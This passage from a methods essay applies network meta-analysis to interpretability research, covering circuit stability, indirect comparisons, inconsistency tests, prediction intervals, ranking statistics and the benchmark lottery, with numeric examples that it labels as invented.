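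van der Ben and colleagues compared architectures with the rest of the procedure fixed, so they did not test whether the gap between two architectures depends on the texts or the describing model. Until somebody does, a reviewer should treat both as possible effect modifiers. Papers would have to report them first, along with the number of draws and how the examples were selected, and van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for this.

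### Circuits that change with the analysis

Circuits are even more sensitive to how researchers look for them. Testing every connection in a model exactly is slow, so many researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the importance of all connections from gradients. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines how stable the circuits found by EAP-family methods are, using three small language models and three tasks, including the Mary-and-John task.

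Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset's examples with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they generated new examples or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

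Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On a task about which year comes later, one combination of settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. Yet the two circuits failed to reproduce the model's answer almost equally often, in 20% and 19% of cases. An NMA of circuit methods pools performance scores, so this instability may matter less for it than for identifying which components matter.

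In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they changed only the inputs. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.39 between circuits for words of similar frequency and 0.37 between circuits for words of different frequency. Connections that appeared for only one frequency group improved performance on the other groups 81–97% as much as on their own group. Makou and colleagues concluded that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation.

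*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is less reassuring. Using GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task, Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst could defend, such as the ablation type and the evaluation metric, with every option drawn from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how widely the computation is spread, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

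Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the work happens in the early layers, and the next (28%) was that it happens in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, disagreement was still 27%.

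Mahale's circuits, unlike those of Makou and colleagues, did not seem interchangeable. Two circuits agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on which examples they got right. This may be because Makou and colleagues used one search method with fixed settings, while Mahale changed the settings and included many tiny circuits that barely performed the task. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's more than 32,000 connections. Mahale tested one model on one task, so the percentages may not hold for other models or tasks.

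Choices that change which of two circuits scores higher are the most worrying for an NMA. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited published circuits to make many of equal size, and ranked them by faithfulness. They then checked whether the higher-ranked circuit in each pair also reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts. On the year task, the ranking was wrong for 4.4% of pairs when they replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and for 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros.

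The circuits were identical in both cases, so the ablation type is an effect modifier. The figures may make replacement from other prompts look better than it is, because Geng and colleagues used the same kind of replacement when they checked the answers. But studies that use different ablations should not be linked, whichever ablation is right.

The level at which each study evaluates circuits also needs checking. Some researchers keep only the connections in the circuit, and others keep every outgoing connection of any component in it. Makou and colleagues found that the second rule could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If two studies use different rules, even a large difference between their effects may have nothing to do with the search methods.

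### Two views of the assumption

Medical statisticians disagree about how to describe what an indirect comparison assumes. The Cochrane chapter by Chaimani and colleagues treats indirect comparisons as observational evidence. Each trial randomly assigns its patients to treatments, but patients are not randomly assigned to trials. If the trials of A against B enrolled sicker patients than the trials of A against C, the difference in severity can distort the comparison of B with C, much as it could in a non-randomized study.

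Ades and colleagues argue that ordinary and network meta-analysis rest on a single assumption, exchangeability. Effects are exchangeable if, before seeing the results, the reviewer has no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. A random-effects model usually expresses this as

$$\delta_{i,AB} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(d_{AB}, \tau^2),$$

where $\delta_{i,AB}$ is the true effect in study $i$ and $d_{AB}$ is the average. In a network, the assumption extends to comparisons that a study did not run. The LoReFT effect that the first laboratory would have found on its own models must come from the same distribution as the one the second laboratory did find. Ades and colleagues think that the various terms in use, such as homogeneity, similarity, transitivity and consistency, have caused confusion, because authors define them differently and sometimes treat two of them as the same.

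Interpretability researchers often choose their setups for reasons connected with the method. *AxBench* used Gemma-2 because public SAEs existed for it. Makou and colleagues used Pythia because its training data are public, which let them count word frequencies. Studies of SAEs are therefore likely to use different models from studies of methods that don't need them.

On the observational view, this is confounding between method and setup. The reviewer should list the likely confounders, restrict the network to studies that match on them, and trust the indirect estimates less than the direct ones. Exchangeability doesn't require setups to be sampled at random, so a deliberate choice of setup is a problem only when the reviewer knows something about the choice that predicts the effect. A preference for Gemma-2 might be harmless if all the methods gain equally from it, but keeping only the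 concepts that match a latent is a problem because the reviewer would expect SAEs to do better on those.

The two views lead to similar checks but differ on how far to trust direct evidence. If all meta-analysis depends on exchangeability, averaging several direct comparisons can go wrong for the same reasons as an indirect comparison. The steering dispute supports Ades and colleagues on this point. *AxBench* compared SAEs directly with prompting, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, but their results are too different to average sensibly.

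Ades and colleagues add that exchangeability doesn't limit how much the true effects vary, and that large variation is dangerous even when the assumption holds. Suppose the true effects vary between setups with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 4 percentage points, and each of the two links in an indirect comparison is supported by one study. This variation alone gives the indirect estimate a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$, or 5.7 points, however many texts each study used. Four studies per link would reduce it to 2.8 points, but most links in the interpretability networks have one.

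Their main remedy is to narrow the question, which reduces the variation. They describe a 2009 Cochrane review of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis that combined different doses and included new patients and patients for whom earlier drugs had failed. Several years later, the same authors published separate network meta-analyses for four groups of patients and kept different doses apart. A similar review of steering might cover only Gemma-2-9B, middle layers, and concepts sampled from the automatic descriptions of SAE latents. *AxBench* would contribute every steering arm except full fine-tuning, which it ran only on the smaller model. Jørgensen and Hansen would contribute only their comparison of prompting with randomly chosen latents, not their forum results, so only one link would have a second study.

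## Estimating indirect comparisons and testing them against direct ones

If the linked studies are similar enough for transitivity to be plausible, a reviewer can calculate an indirect comparison with a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether the result is right. Where direct evidence also exists, the reviewer can check whether the two agree, but a useful check needs more studies than interpretability research usually has.

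### An indirect estimate and its error

The numbers in this example are invented. Several laboratories test methods for detecting a concept in text and score them by AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1. One laboratory finds that a difference-in-means vector scores 0.04 below a probe, with a standard error of 0.015. Another finds that a single SAE latent scores 0.10 below a probe, with a standard error of 0.020. With $d_{VP}$ for the vector's lead over the probe and $d_{SP}$ for the latent's lead over the probe (both negative here), the latent's lead over the vector is

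$$\hat d_{SV} = \hat d_{SP} - \hat d_{VP} = -0.10 - (-0.04) = -0.06.$$

The laboratories worked independently, so the variances add, even though we subtract the effects:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat d_{SV}) = 0.020^2 + 0.015^2 = 0.025^2.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to −0.01, so the latent appears to be worse than the vector, although nobody has compared them.

An indirect estimate of this kind is always less precise than the results it comes from, and longer routes are worse because every link adds variance. Davies and Galla (2022), in *Network Meta-Analysis*, an introduction to the technique for physicists, point out that variances in a network combine like electrical resistances. The variances of links in a chain add, as resistances do in series. Combining separate routes between the same two methods gives a lower variance than any one route, just as resistors in parallel have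 less resistance together than any one of them alone.

Now a third laboratory compares the latent with the vector directly and finds the latent ahead by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.030. The reviewer can pool the direct and indirect estimates with the usual weights of one over the variance:

$$\frac{-0.06/0.025^2 + 0.02/0.030^2}{1/0.025^2 + 1/0.030^2} = -0.027,$$

with a standard error of 0.019. The indirect estimate gets 59% of the weight because it is the more precise of the two. The formula gives direct evidence no special preference, and Ades and colleagues found no theoretical reason why it should.

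Indirect evidence can change an estimate substantially when there is little direct evidence. Chaimani and colleagues give an example from treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding. In trials that compared the Mirena coil directly with an older surgical technique, the odds ratio for patient dissatisfaction was 2.84 (95% interval 0.51 to 15.87). In the NMA, it was 0.88 (0.43 to 1.84). The estimate changed direction and became far more precise, but the interval still includes 1, so it doesn't establish which treatment is better.

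### Fitting the whole network

In a larger network, the reviewer estimates all the comparisons together in one regression. Davies and Galla set this out as a least-squares problem. The reviewer picks one method as the reference, here the probe, and estimates every other method's lead over it. For the three laboratories, the model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.04 \\ -0.10 \\ 0.02 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d_{VP} \\ d_{SP} \end{pmatrix} + \eta + \varepsilon.$$

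The bottom row describes the laboratory that compared the latent with the vector, so it subtracts one lead from the other. The term $\varepsilon$ is sampling error, and $\eta$ is the difference between the true effect in a study's setup and the average effect. In general, with $y$ for the observed effects and $X$ for the matrix of ones and zeros,

$$\hat d = (X^\top W X)^{-1} X^\top W y, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat d) = (X^\top W X)^{-1}, \qquad W = (V + \Sigma)^{-1},$$

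where $V$ contains the sampling variances and covariances, and $\Sigma$ contains those due to heterogeneity.

If we ignore heterogeneity for now, the vector scores 0.052 below the probe (standard error 0.014) and the latent 0.079 below it (standard error 0.017). The difference between them is −0.027, as before. The result from the laboratory that never tested a probe has therefore changed both estimates against the probe. The three original results are inconsistent by 0.08, and the regression adjusts each in proportion to its variance. The least precise result moves by 0.047 and the most precise by 0.012. An error in one study can therefore affect comparisons that the study didn't make, as well as summaries such as P-scores, which are calculated from the same estimates and covariances.

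A study that tests all three methods adds two rows, whose errors are correlated because both rows use the same probe score. Heterogeneity adds to the correlation. The usual model gives each lead over the probe a variance of $\tau^2$ and each pair of leads a covariance of $\tau^2/2$. The true lead of the latent over the vector in that study then has a variance of

$$\tau^2 + \tau^2 - 2\,(\tau^2/2) = \tau^2,$$

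which is the same as for any other pair. In an indirect comparison through two separate studies, heterogeneity counts twice and contributes $2\tau^2$. A single study with all the methods is therefore more informative about a given pair than separate studies of similar size that share only a comparator.

This model uses one value of tau for every comparison. Chaimani and colleagues explain that this lets a comparison with one or two trials use information about heterogeneity from other comparisons. However, variation elsewhere in the network can also make the estimate for a well-studied comparison less precise. The more basic problem in interpretability is that hardly any comparison has enough studies to estimate tau.

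### When the direct and indirect estimates disagree

The pooled estimate of −0.027 hides the fact that the laboratories disagree. The direct estimate favours the latent and the indirect one favours the vector. The gap between them, which statisticians call the inconsistency factor, is 0.02 − (−0.06) = 0.08. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.030^2 + 0.025^2} = 0.039$, so

$$z = \frac{0.08}{0.039} = 2.05.$$

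If the direct and indirect evidence really agreed, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.003 to 0.157, so the true disagreement could be trivial or larger than any difference between the methods.

A common mistake is to compare the direct estimate with the network estimate, which already includes the direct evidence and so is bound to look similar. In our example the two differ by only 0.047, little more than half the gap between the direct and indirect estimates. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues found that reviewers had made this comparison in 21 of 151 medical networks with loops, and classed it as inappropriate.

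The reviewer also can't tell from the gap which laboratory is responsible, because all three results contribute to it and it is the same whichever comparison we treat as the direct one. The reviewer has to go back to the studies to find out. For example, the third laboratory may have used labelled data to choose its latent, a step that raised detection AUROC by more than 0.2 in *AxBench*. In that case, the laboratories tested different versions of the method, and the reviewer should give each version its own node.

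### Why heterogeneity hides the disagreement

So far we have assumed that the true effects don't vary between setups. Suppose instead that they vary with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.03. Each study's variance then grows by $0.03^2$.

| | $\tau = 0$ | $\tau = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect estimate, latent against vector | −0.060 (0.025) | −0.060 (0.049) |
| Direct estimate, latent against vector | 0.020 (0.030) | 0.020 (0.042) |
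| Gap | 0.080 (0.039) | 0.080 (0.065) |
| z | 2.05 | 1.23 |
| Pooled estimate, latent against vector | −0.027 (0.019) | −0.014 (0.032) |

The gap is still 0.08 but is no longer statistically significant, because differences between setups could plausibly produce a gap that large. The direct estimate now has more weight than the indirect one, because only the indirect one includes the extra variance twice.

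The random-effects model makes the disagreement less surprising but does not remove its cause. If the gap arose because the laboratories selected latents differently, −0.014 is an average over two versions of the method.

The value of tau may even come from the disagreement itself. A common way to estimate tau is to find the value at which the expected misfit equals the observed misfit. With one study per comparison, the gap is the only misfit in our example, and its expected square is the sum of the three sampling variances plus $3\tau^2$. Setting this equal to the observed square gives

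$$0.08^2 = 0.001525 + 3\tau^2, \qquad \tau = 0.040.$$

With that tau, the standard error of the gap is 0.08 and z is exactly 1. A gap of 0.30 would give a larger tau but the same z. The test cannot detect disagreement here, because the analysis counts all of it as heterogeneity. To separate disagreement from heterogeneity, the reviewer needs several studies of at least one comparison, or an estimate of tau from elsewhere.

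Medical researchers can borrow an estimate of tau from large collections of past meta-analyses, but interpretability has no such collections. A reviewer could measure how much an effect varies between the models and layers in *AxBench*, but that would probably underestimate tau, since all those results share the same concepts, judge and code. Until a better estimate is available, it seems sensible to report the analysis at several values of tau.

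### Tests for larger networks

The calculation above is a loop test. A reviewer can repeat it for every loop in a network, but the loops overlap, and when there are many, some will show a significant gap by chance. Node-splitting (also called side-splitting) instead tests each comparison that has direct evidence. It estimates the comparison once from that direct evidence and once from the rest of the network, then compares the two estimates. This uses more of the evidence than testing a single loop.

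The design-by-treatment model tests the whole network for disagreement at once. A design is the set of methods that a study compared, such as probe and vector, or probe, vector and latent. The model lets the effects differ between designs and tests whether all those differences are zero. It can detect disagreement around a loop, or between two-arm and three-arm studies of the same pair. But it doesn't show where the disagreement is, and it may add so many parameters that it has little power to detect a real one.

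*A Path‐Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network Meta‐Analysis* (Tahmasebi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents a small constructed network in which these tests give different answers. It has four treatments, here called A to D, and every direct result has a standard error of 0.3. In the direct evidence, A beats C by 2 points. A beats B by 0.5 and B beats C by 0.5, so the route through B gives A a lead of 1 over C. A beats D by 1.5 and D beats C by 1.5, so the route through D gives a lead of 3. The two indirect estimates disagree badly, but their average is 2, the same as the direct result.

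| Test | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loop test | Direct and indirect evidence around one loop | p = 0.05 for A–B–C and for A–D–C; 0.0008 for A–B–C–D |
| Node-splitting | Direct evidence and all indirect evidence pooled | p = 1 for A against C; 0.006 for B against C |
| Design-by-treatment | All the designs together | p = 0.003 |
| Path-based test | Every route between two treatments, kept separate | p = 0.003 for A against C and for B against C |

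Node-splitting misses the conflict over A and C because it pools the two routes before comparing them with the direct estimate. Tahmasebi and colleagues' path-based test keeps the routes separate, and they found a similar case in real data on diabetes drugs. For metformin against placebo, the direct estimate of the change in a blood sugar measure was −1.15 and the pooled indirect estimate was −1.06, so node-splitting detected no conflict (p = 0.45). But the separate routes gave estimates from −0.32 to −1.46, and the path-based test did detect a conflict (p = 0.001). That analysis assumed no heterogeneity, so ordinary variation between trials might account for some of the disagreement.

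Conflicting test results also occur in routine reviews. *Network meta-analysis of the efficacy of different exercise therapies*, on knee osteoarthritis, used loop tests, node-splitting and the design-by-treatment model. For muscle strength, the loop tests found one inconsistent loop, but the other two methods found no inconsistency. The inconsistency disappeared when the reviewers left out one study, which combined yoga with gait training for only four weeks. They took this as a sign that the study was influential, not as proof that its unusual treatment caused the inconsistency. That caution seems right, because removing studies until a test passes could easily hide a real inconsistency.

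When studies have several arms, inconsistency is hard to distinguish from heterogeneity. *AxBench* and Jørgensen and Hansen report different leads for prompting over SAE latents chosen with labels. The design-by-treatment model treats this difference as inconsistency, since the two studies compared different sets of methods. One could equally call it heterogeneity, as in an ordinary meta-analysis of two studies of the same pair. Turner, Band and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to evaluating loop inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, show that data cannot determine which description is right. They prefer to count variation as heterogeneity wherever possible, because the model is then simpler and its test for inconsistency uses only one parameter for each independent loop. This test should have more power than the one in the design-by-treatment model, though they had not yet confirmed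 this in simulations.

Their method can't yet handle studies with four or more arms. They consider this a minor limitation in medicine, where such trials are relatively rare, but it would exclude most interpretability benchmarks.

Turner and colleagues also say that a reviewer who finds inconsistency can look for errors in the data, test whether study features explain the conflict, report results from a model that allows for inconsistency, or decide not to combine the studies. Allowing for inconsistency may change the estimates little in practice. Ades and colleagues cite two papers that compared models with and without inconsistency, in which the estimates differed by at most a fraction of tau.

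### Networks that allow no test

A star-shaped network has no loops, so only one route connects any two methods, and the reviewer cannot check an indirect estimate against a direct one. If the third laboratory in our example had never run its study, the reviewer would report that the latent scores 0.06 below the vector, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and would see no sign of a problem in the data.

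*Comparative Effectiveness and Safety of Acupuncture-Related Therapies for Psoriasis Vulgaris* had a nearly star-shaped network for its severity measure, with a single loop. The reviewers could test only the three comparisons in that loop. Each test gave p = 0.538, as did the test of the whole network, because a single loop has only one independent difference between direct and indirect evidence. Heterogeneity accounted for about 94% of the variation between the results, so even a large difference might not have been statistically significant.

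A network without loops cannot be tested for consistency, but reviewers sometimes write as if it needed no test. *Comparative efficacy of different scoliosis-specific exercise protocols on cobb angle* first describes testing as "not required" for such networks, then correctly adds that their consistency could not be evaluated and that readers should treat the resulting rankings as highly exploratory.

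A loop inside a single study can't reveal inconsistency either, because its results always agree. For this reason, *Network Meta-Analysis of Perioperative Analgesic Effects of Different Interventions on Postoperative Pain* disregarded a triangle of treatments from one article.

Two networks show the effect of this rule. Turner and colleagues analysed 111 trials of twelve antidepressants, tested 31 independent loops, and found no evidence of inconsistency overall (p = 0.51). The twelve steering arms in *AxBench* form 55 independent loops, but none of them can be used to test for inconsistency.

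The concept-detection network has one loop that crosses studies. *AxBench* compares the linear probe with a single latent, Karvonen and colleagues compare a single latent with several, and Kantamneni and colleagues compare several latents with the probe. The path-based test would add nothing here. Two routes connect difference-in-means to a classifier on several latents, one through the probe and one through the single latent, but both start in *AxBench*, so the difference between them is the gap in that same loop.

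Heterogeneity limits this test too, however large the studies are. With one study on each of the loop's three sides and no sampling error, a tau of 0.03 would give the gap between the direct and indirect estimates a standard error of $\sqrt{3} \times 0.03 = 0.052$, so only a gap above 0.10 would be significant.

### How often medical networks disagree

*Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics* (Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues, 2021) applied the design-by-treatment test to 201 published medical networks, each with at least four treatments, at least one loop and a yes-or-no outcome. The test was significant at the 5% level in 14% of the networks and at the 10% level in 20%. If every network had been consistent, these figures would have been about 5% and 10%.

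The share of networks that are truly inconsistent depends on the power of the test. Call that share $q$. If the test wrongly flags 5% of the consistent networks, then

$$0.14 = 0.05\,(1 - q) + \text{power} \times q.$$

Veroniki and colleagues assumed a power between 50% and 80%, which puts $q$ between 12% and 20%. If the power is only 25%, the same formula gives 45%. The estimate is therefore quite uncertain, especially since they themselves call the test weak.

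In our worked example, the test would have low power. If the true average gap were 0.08, a test at the 5% level would detect it 54% of the time without heterogeneity and only 23% of the time with a tau of 0.03.

Veroniki and colleagues also saw signs that heterogeneity was masking inconsistency. In networks that failed the test, the estimate of heterogeneity was larger when the model assumed consistency than when it allowed for inconsistency. A reviewer can fit both models and compare tau. If tau is much smaller in the model that allows for inconsistency, part of what looked like ordinary variation between studies was probably inconsistency between designs.

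Direct and indirect estimates may conflict seriously even when a test for inconsistency isn't significant. Chaimani and colleagues show node-splitting results for a network of treatments to prevent further vascular events after a stroke. None of the seven comparisons with direct evidence was significantly inconsistent. But for one of them, the direct estimate was −0.45, the indirect estimate was −0.32, and the standard error of the difference was 0.13. The 95% interval for that difference extends to about −0.39, nearly as large as the effect. Chaimani and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether such an interval includes differences that would matter in practice rather than rely on the p-value.

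### Expected error with few studies

Of the 201 medical networks, 92.5% had at least one comparison based on a single study, and Ades and colleagues put the median at 1.3 studies per direct comparison. They use a simple calculation to show why having so few studies is dangerous even when the studies are perfectly exchangeable.

Suppose a treatment's true effect is 1 in half of all trials and 2 in the other half, because of an unnoticed effect modifier. The average effect is 1.5, and every trial is so large that it has no sampling error. A meta-analysis of such trials is unbiased, since its errors in either direction cancel in the long run. But any single trial gives either 1 or 2, so it is always wrong by 0.5. The average of two trials is wrong by 0.5 half the time and otherwise right, so its expected error is 0.25. With ten trials, the expected error is still 0.12.

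Indirect comparisons can be less accurate than direct ones, even when both are unbiased. Suppose that A is a placebo and that the hidden modifier adds the same amount to the effects of B and C. The modifier then doesn't change the difference between B and C, so a trial comparing them directly would avoid this error. But an indirect comparison through A depends on how many trials on each side happened to have the modifier. Extending the calculation gives an expected error of 0.375 with two trials on each side and 0.18 with ten.

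The same thing could happen with two SAE-based methods that were each compared with a probe. If half the models studied have good SAEs and half have poor ones, both methods will do better on the models with good SAEs. An indirect comparison might then favour whichever method was tested on the better SAEs, even if nobody chose the models with the result in mind. Nearly every link in the detection network rests on one study, so averaging across studies can do little to reduce this error.

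### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval covers only the average effect, but someone choosing a method usually wants to know how it will do in one new setup, such as their own model and data. A prediction interval answers that question by adding the variation between setups to the uncertainty about the average:

$$\hat d \pm 1.96\sqrt{SE^2 + \tau^2}.$$

A well-known medical case shows the difference. A 1993 meta-analysis suggested that magnesium was effective after a heart attack, but a very large later trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit, and leading experts called the earlier result misleading. Ades and colleagues point out that the earlier trials had varied enormously, with a tau of 0.58 on the log odds scale, so effects three times larger or smaller than the typical one were to be expected. The ISIS-4 result differed significantly from the pooled average but lay well within the prediction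 interval, so anyone who had looked at that interval would have known that a trial with no benefit was quite possible.

Here are both intervals for the invented example, with a tau of 0.03.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector against probe | −0.061 | −0.118 to −0.005 | −0.143 to 0.020 |
| Latent against probe | −0.075 | −0.134 to −0.017 | −0.159 to 0.008 |
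| Latent against vector | −0.014 | −0.077 to 0.049 | −0.100 to 0.072 |

On average, the probe beats both other methods. The confidence intervals exclude zero, but the prediction intervals include it. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the vector would beat the probe in about 7% of new setups, and the latent would beat the probe in about 4%. The latent would beat the vector in about 37%, so the network is very little help in choosing between those two.

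These intervals are too narrow because they treat tau as known. If tau were 0.06, the prediction interval for the latent against the probe would run from −0.23 to 0.08. The intervals also describe the true difference in a new setup, so a practitioner who tests both methods on a few hundred texts should expect the observed difference to vary more than they indicate.

A prediction interval also applies only to setups that resemble those in the network. *A causal inference approach to network meta-analysis* (Schnitzer, Steele et al., 2016) defines the target of a medical NMA as the combined population from which its trials could have drawn their patients. If every detection study used Gemma-2, the target would be other experiments on Gemma-2, and the interval might not hold for a model from a different family.

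## Ranking methods when benchmarks and metrics disagree

Many readers of a comparison mainly want to know which method came first. A network meta-analysis can rank methods from its estimates, and machine learning researchers also have ranking tools that need only a table of scores. Both kinds of ranking leave out information, and the order can depend on which methods, metrics and benchmarks the analyst included.

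### Rank probabilities, SUCRA and P-scores

An NMA estimates every difference between methods along with its uncertainty, so an analyst can estimate how likely each method is to hold each rank. The analyst usually draws thousands of plausible sets of true effects from the fitted model and ranks the methods in each set. The share of draws in which method $i$ comes $r$-th is its rank probability, $P_i(r)$. For the invented example of the probe, the difference-in-means vector and the SAE latent, with a tau of 0.03, the rank probabilities are roughly as follows.

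| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 98% | 2% | under 1% |
| Vector | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| Latent | under 1% | 33% | 67% |

With ten methods this table would have 100 cells, so analysts often reduce each row to one number. The most common is SUCRA, short for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve". Davies and Galla (2020), in *Degree irregularity and rank probability bias in network meta-analysis*, define it for $N$ methods as

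$$\mathrm{SUCRA}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{r=1}^{N-1} F_i(r) = \frac{N - \mathrm{E}[r_i]}{N-1},$$

where $F_i(r)$ is the probability that method $i$ has rank $r$ or better and $\mathrm{E}[r_i]$ is its expected rank. A method that is certain to be best gets 1, and one that is certain to be worst gets 0. The vector comes first with probability 0.016 and first or second with probability 0.670, so its SUCRA is (0.016 + 0.670)/2 = 0.34.

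The P-score gives nearly the same number without any random draws. It is the average probability that a method beats each of its rivals:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat d_{ij}}{SE_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\hat d_{ij}$ is the estimated lead of method $i$ over method $j$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two agree because a method's expected rank is one plus the expected number of rivals that beat it.

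| | P-score, $\tau = 0$ | P-score, $\tau = 0.03$ | The same for one new setup, $\tau = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Vector | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Latent | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Without heterogeneity, the vector has a 92% chance of beating the latent. With a tau of 0.03, that chance falls to 67% and the two P-scores move closer together. The last column, like a prediction interval, applies to a single new setup, where the vector has a 63% chance of beating the latent.

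### What a P-score leaves out

Most importantly, P-scores leave out the size of the difference between methods. In the first column, the probe scores 1.00 and the latent 0.04, but the estimated gap between them is 0.079 AUROC. If every estimate and standard error were ten times smaller, the gap would be 0.008, which hardly anyone would care about, and the P-scores would be exactly the same.

A P-score also depends on which other methods are in the network. Suppose a reviewer adds a random direction that has been compared only with the probe and certainly loses to all three methods. With a tau of 0.03, the vector's P-score rises from 0.34 to 0.56 and the latent's from 0.17 to 0.45, although the evidence about both is unchanged. P-scores from analyses with different sets of methods are therefore not comparable.

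P-scores also don't show when the evidence conflicts. The only laboratory that compared the latent with the vector directly found that the latent did better. That result alone would give the latent a 75% chance of being the better method, but the vector has the higher P-score.

Rank probabilities can also be biased when some methods have many more studies than others. Davies and Galla simulated networks of four equally effective treatments, so each treatment should have had a 25% chance of each rank. In one network, three treatments had 1, 5 and 15 trials against the fourth. The analysis overestimated the probabilities that the least-studied treatment was best and that it was worst. It underestimated both probabilities for the most-studied treatment.

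The estimated effects showed no such bias. The bias probably arises because a treatment with few trials has an imprecise estimate, which lands far above or far below the others more often. In an extreme case, three methods are equally good, but two are measured exactly and the third hardly at all. The third comes first in about half the draws and last in the other half, so its chance of being best appears to be 50% when it should be 33%.

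Its SUCRA is still 0.5, because the errors at the two ends cancel. In the simulations with equal treatments, the bias in SUCRA was about a tenth of the bias in rank probabilities. When the treatments really differed, the errors did not fully cancel, and the bias in SUCRA grew as the numbers of trials became more uneven.

A reviewer who reports only the probability of being best will tend to overrate new interpretability methods, which often have one small study behind them. Davies and Galla noted in 2020 that this probability was still the most common ranking statistic in published NMAs. They found that adding trials did not reliably reduce the bias unless the new trials made the network more even, so a second study of a neglected method may improve a ranking more than a tenth study of linear probes.

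### Average ranks in machine learning

Machine learning researchers often rank methods without estimating effects. They rank the $k$ methods separately on each of $n$ datasets and then average each method's ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks, $\bar R_j$, differ by more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

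If all the methods are equally good, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. If the test is significant, researchers can compare pairs with the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods different when their average ranks differ by more than

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}.$$

For five methods at the 5% level, $q$ is 2.73. The critical difference is then 0.59 ranks with 108 datasets and 2.73 ranks with five datasets, where the largest possible gap between average ranks is 4. A critical difference diagram places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those whose ranks do not differ significantly.

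Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) show in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* that these diagrams can change when researchers add or remove a method. In an invented example, the vector narrowly beats the probe on three of five datasets and loses to it on the other two, so the vector's average rank is 1.4 and the probe's is 1.6. If researchers add a third method that comes last on the first three datasets and between the vector and the probe on the other two, the vector's average rank becomes 1.8 while the probe's stays at 1.6, so the probe now leads.

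The same thing happened with real time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. When Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues replaced ResNet with STSF in the comparison, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime and the difference between the two became statistically significant, even though neither one's scores had changed. Researchers could similarly improve their own method's average rank by adding a weakened copy of it, because the original would beat the copy on most datasets.

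The Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of pairs tested, caused the change in significance. It compares the smallest p-value with the strictest threshold and then relaxes the threshold step by step, so whether one pair differs significantly depends on the p-values of all the others. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took four classifiers and added four more from a pool of 19, which can be done in 3,876 ways. The significance results for the original four followed one of four patterns, and the most common pattern appeared in 1,876 cases, fewer than half.

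Their alternative, the Multiple Comparison Matrix, is a grid with a cell for each pair of methods. Each cell gives the average difference in score, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For example, the classifier MultiROCKET beats ROCKET by 0.0119 in accuracy on average, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses (p = 0.0023). Adding or removing other methods doesn't change these numbers. The grid lists methods by average score, so their relative order doesn't change either.

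The drawback is more false positives. Twelve equally good methods form 66 pairs, and about three of those would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this because they use the p-value only to describe how strongly two sets of scores differ, not to draw conclusions about new datasets.

Adding a method to a network meta-analysis can also change the estimated difference between two other methods, but with better reason, because the new studies may provide indirect evidence about that pair or about how much effects vary. P-scores, however, share the defect of average ranks: they depend on which other methods are included. A table of pairwise differences with their intervals is therefore a better main result than a ranking.

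### The benchmark lottery

Even a stable summary of the scores depends on which benchmarks supplied them. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *The Benchmark Lottery*, arguing that a method may seem superior because it suits the benchmarks a research community happens to have adopted. They tested this by recalculating rankings from four well-known collections of tasks, all of which compare models or learning algorithms, not interpretability methods.

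SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models by their average score on every possible subset of the tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 possible subsets of four tasks. Almost 60 of those 70 rankings differed from each other in their top three models.

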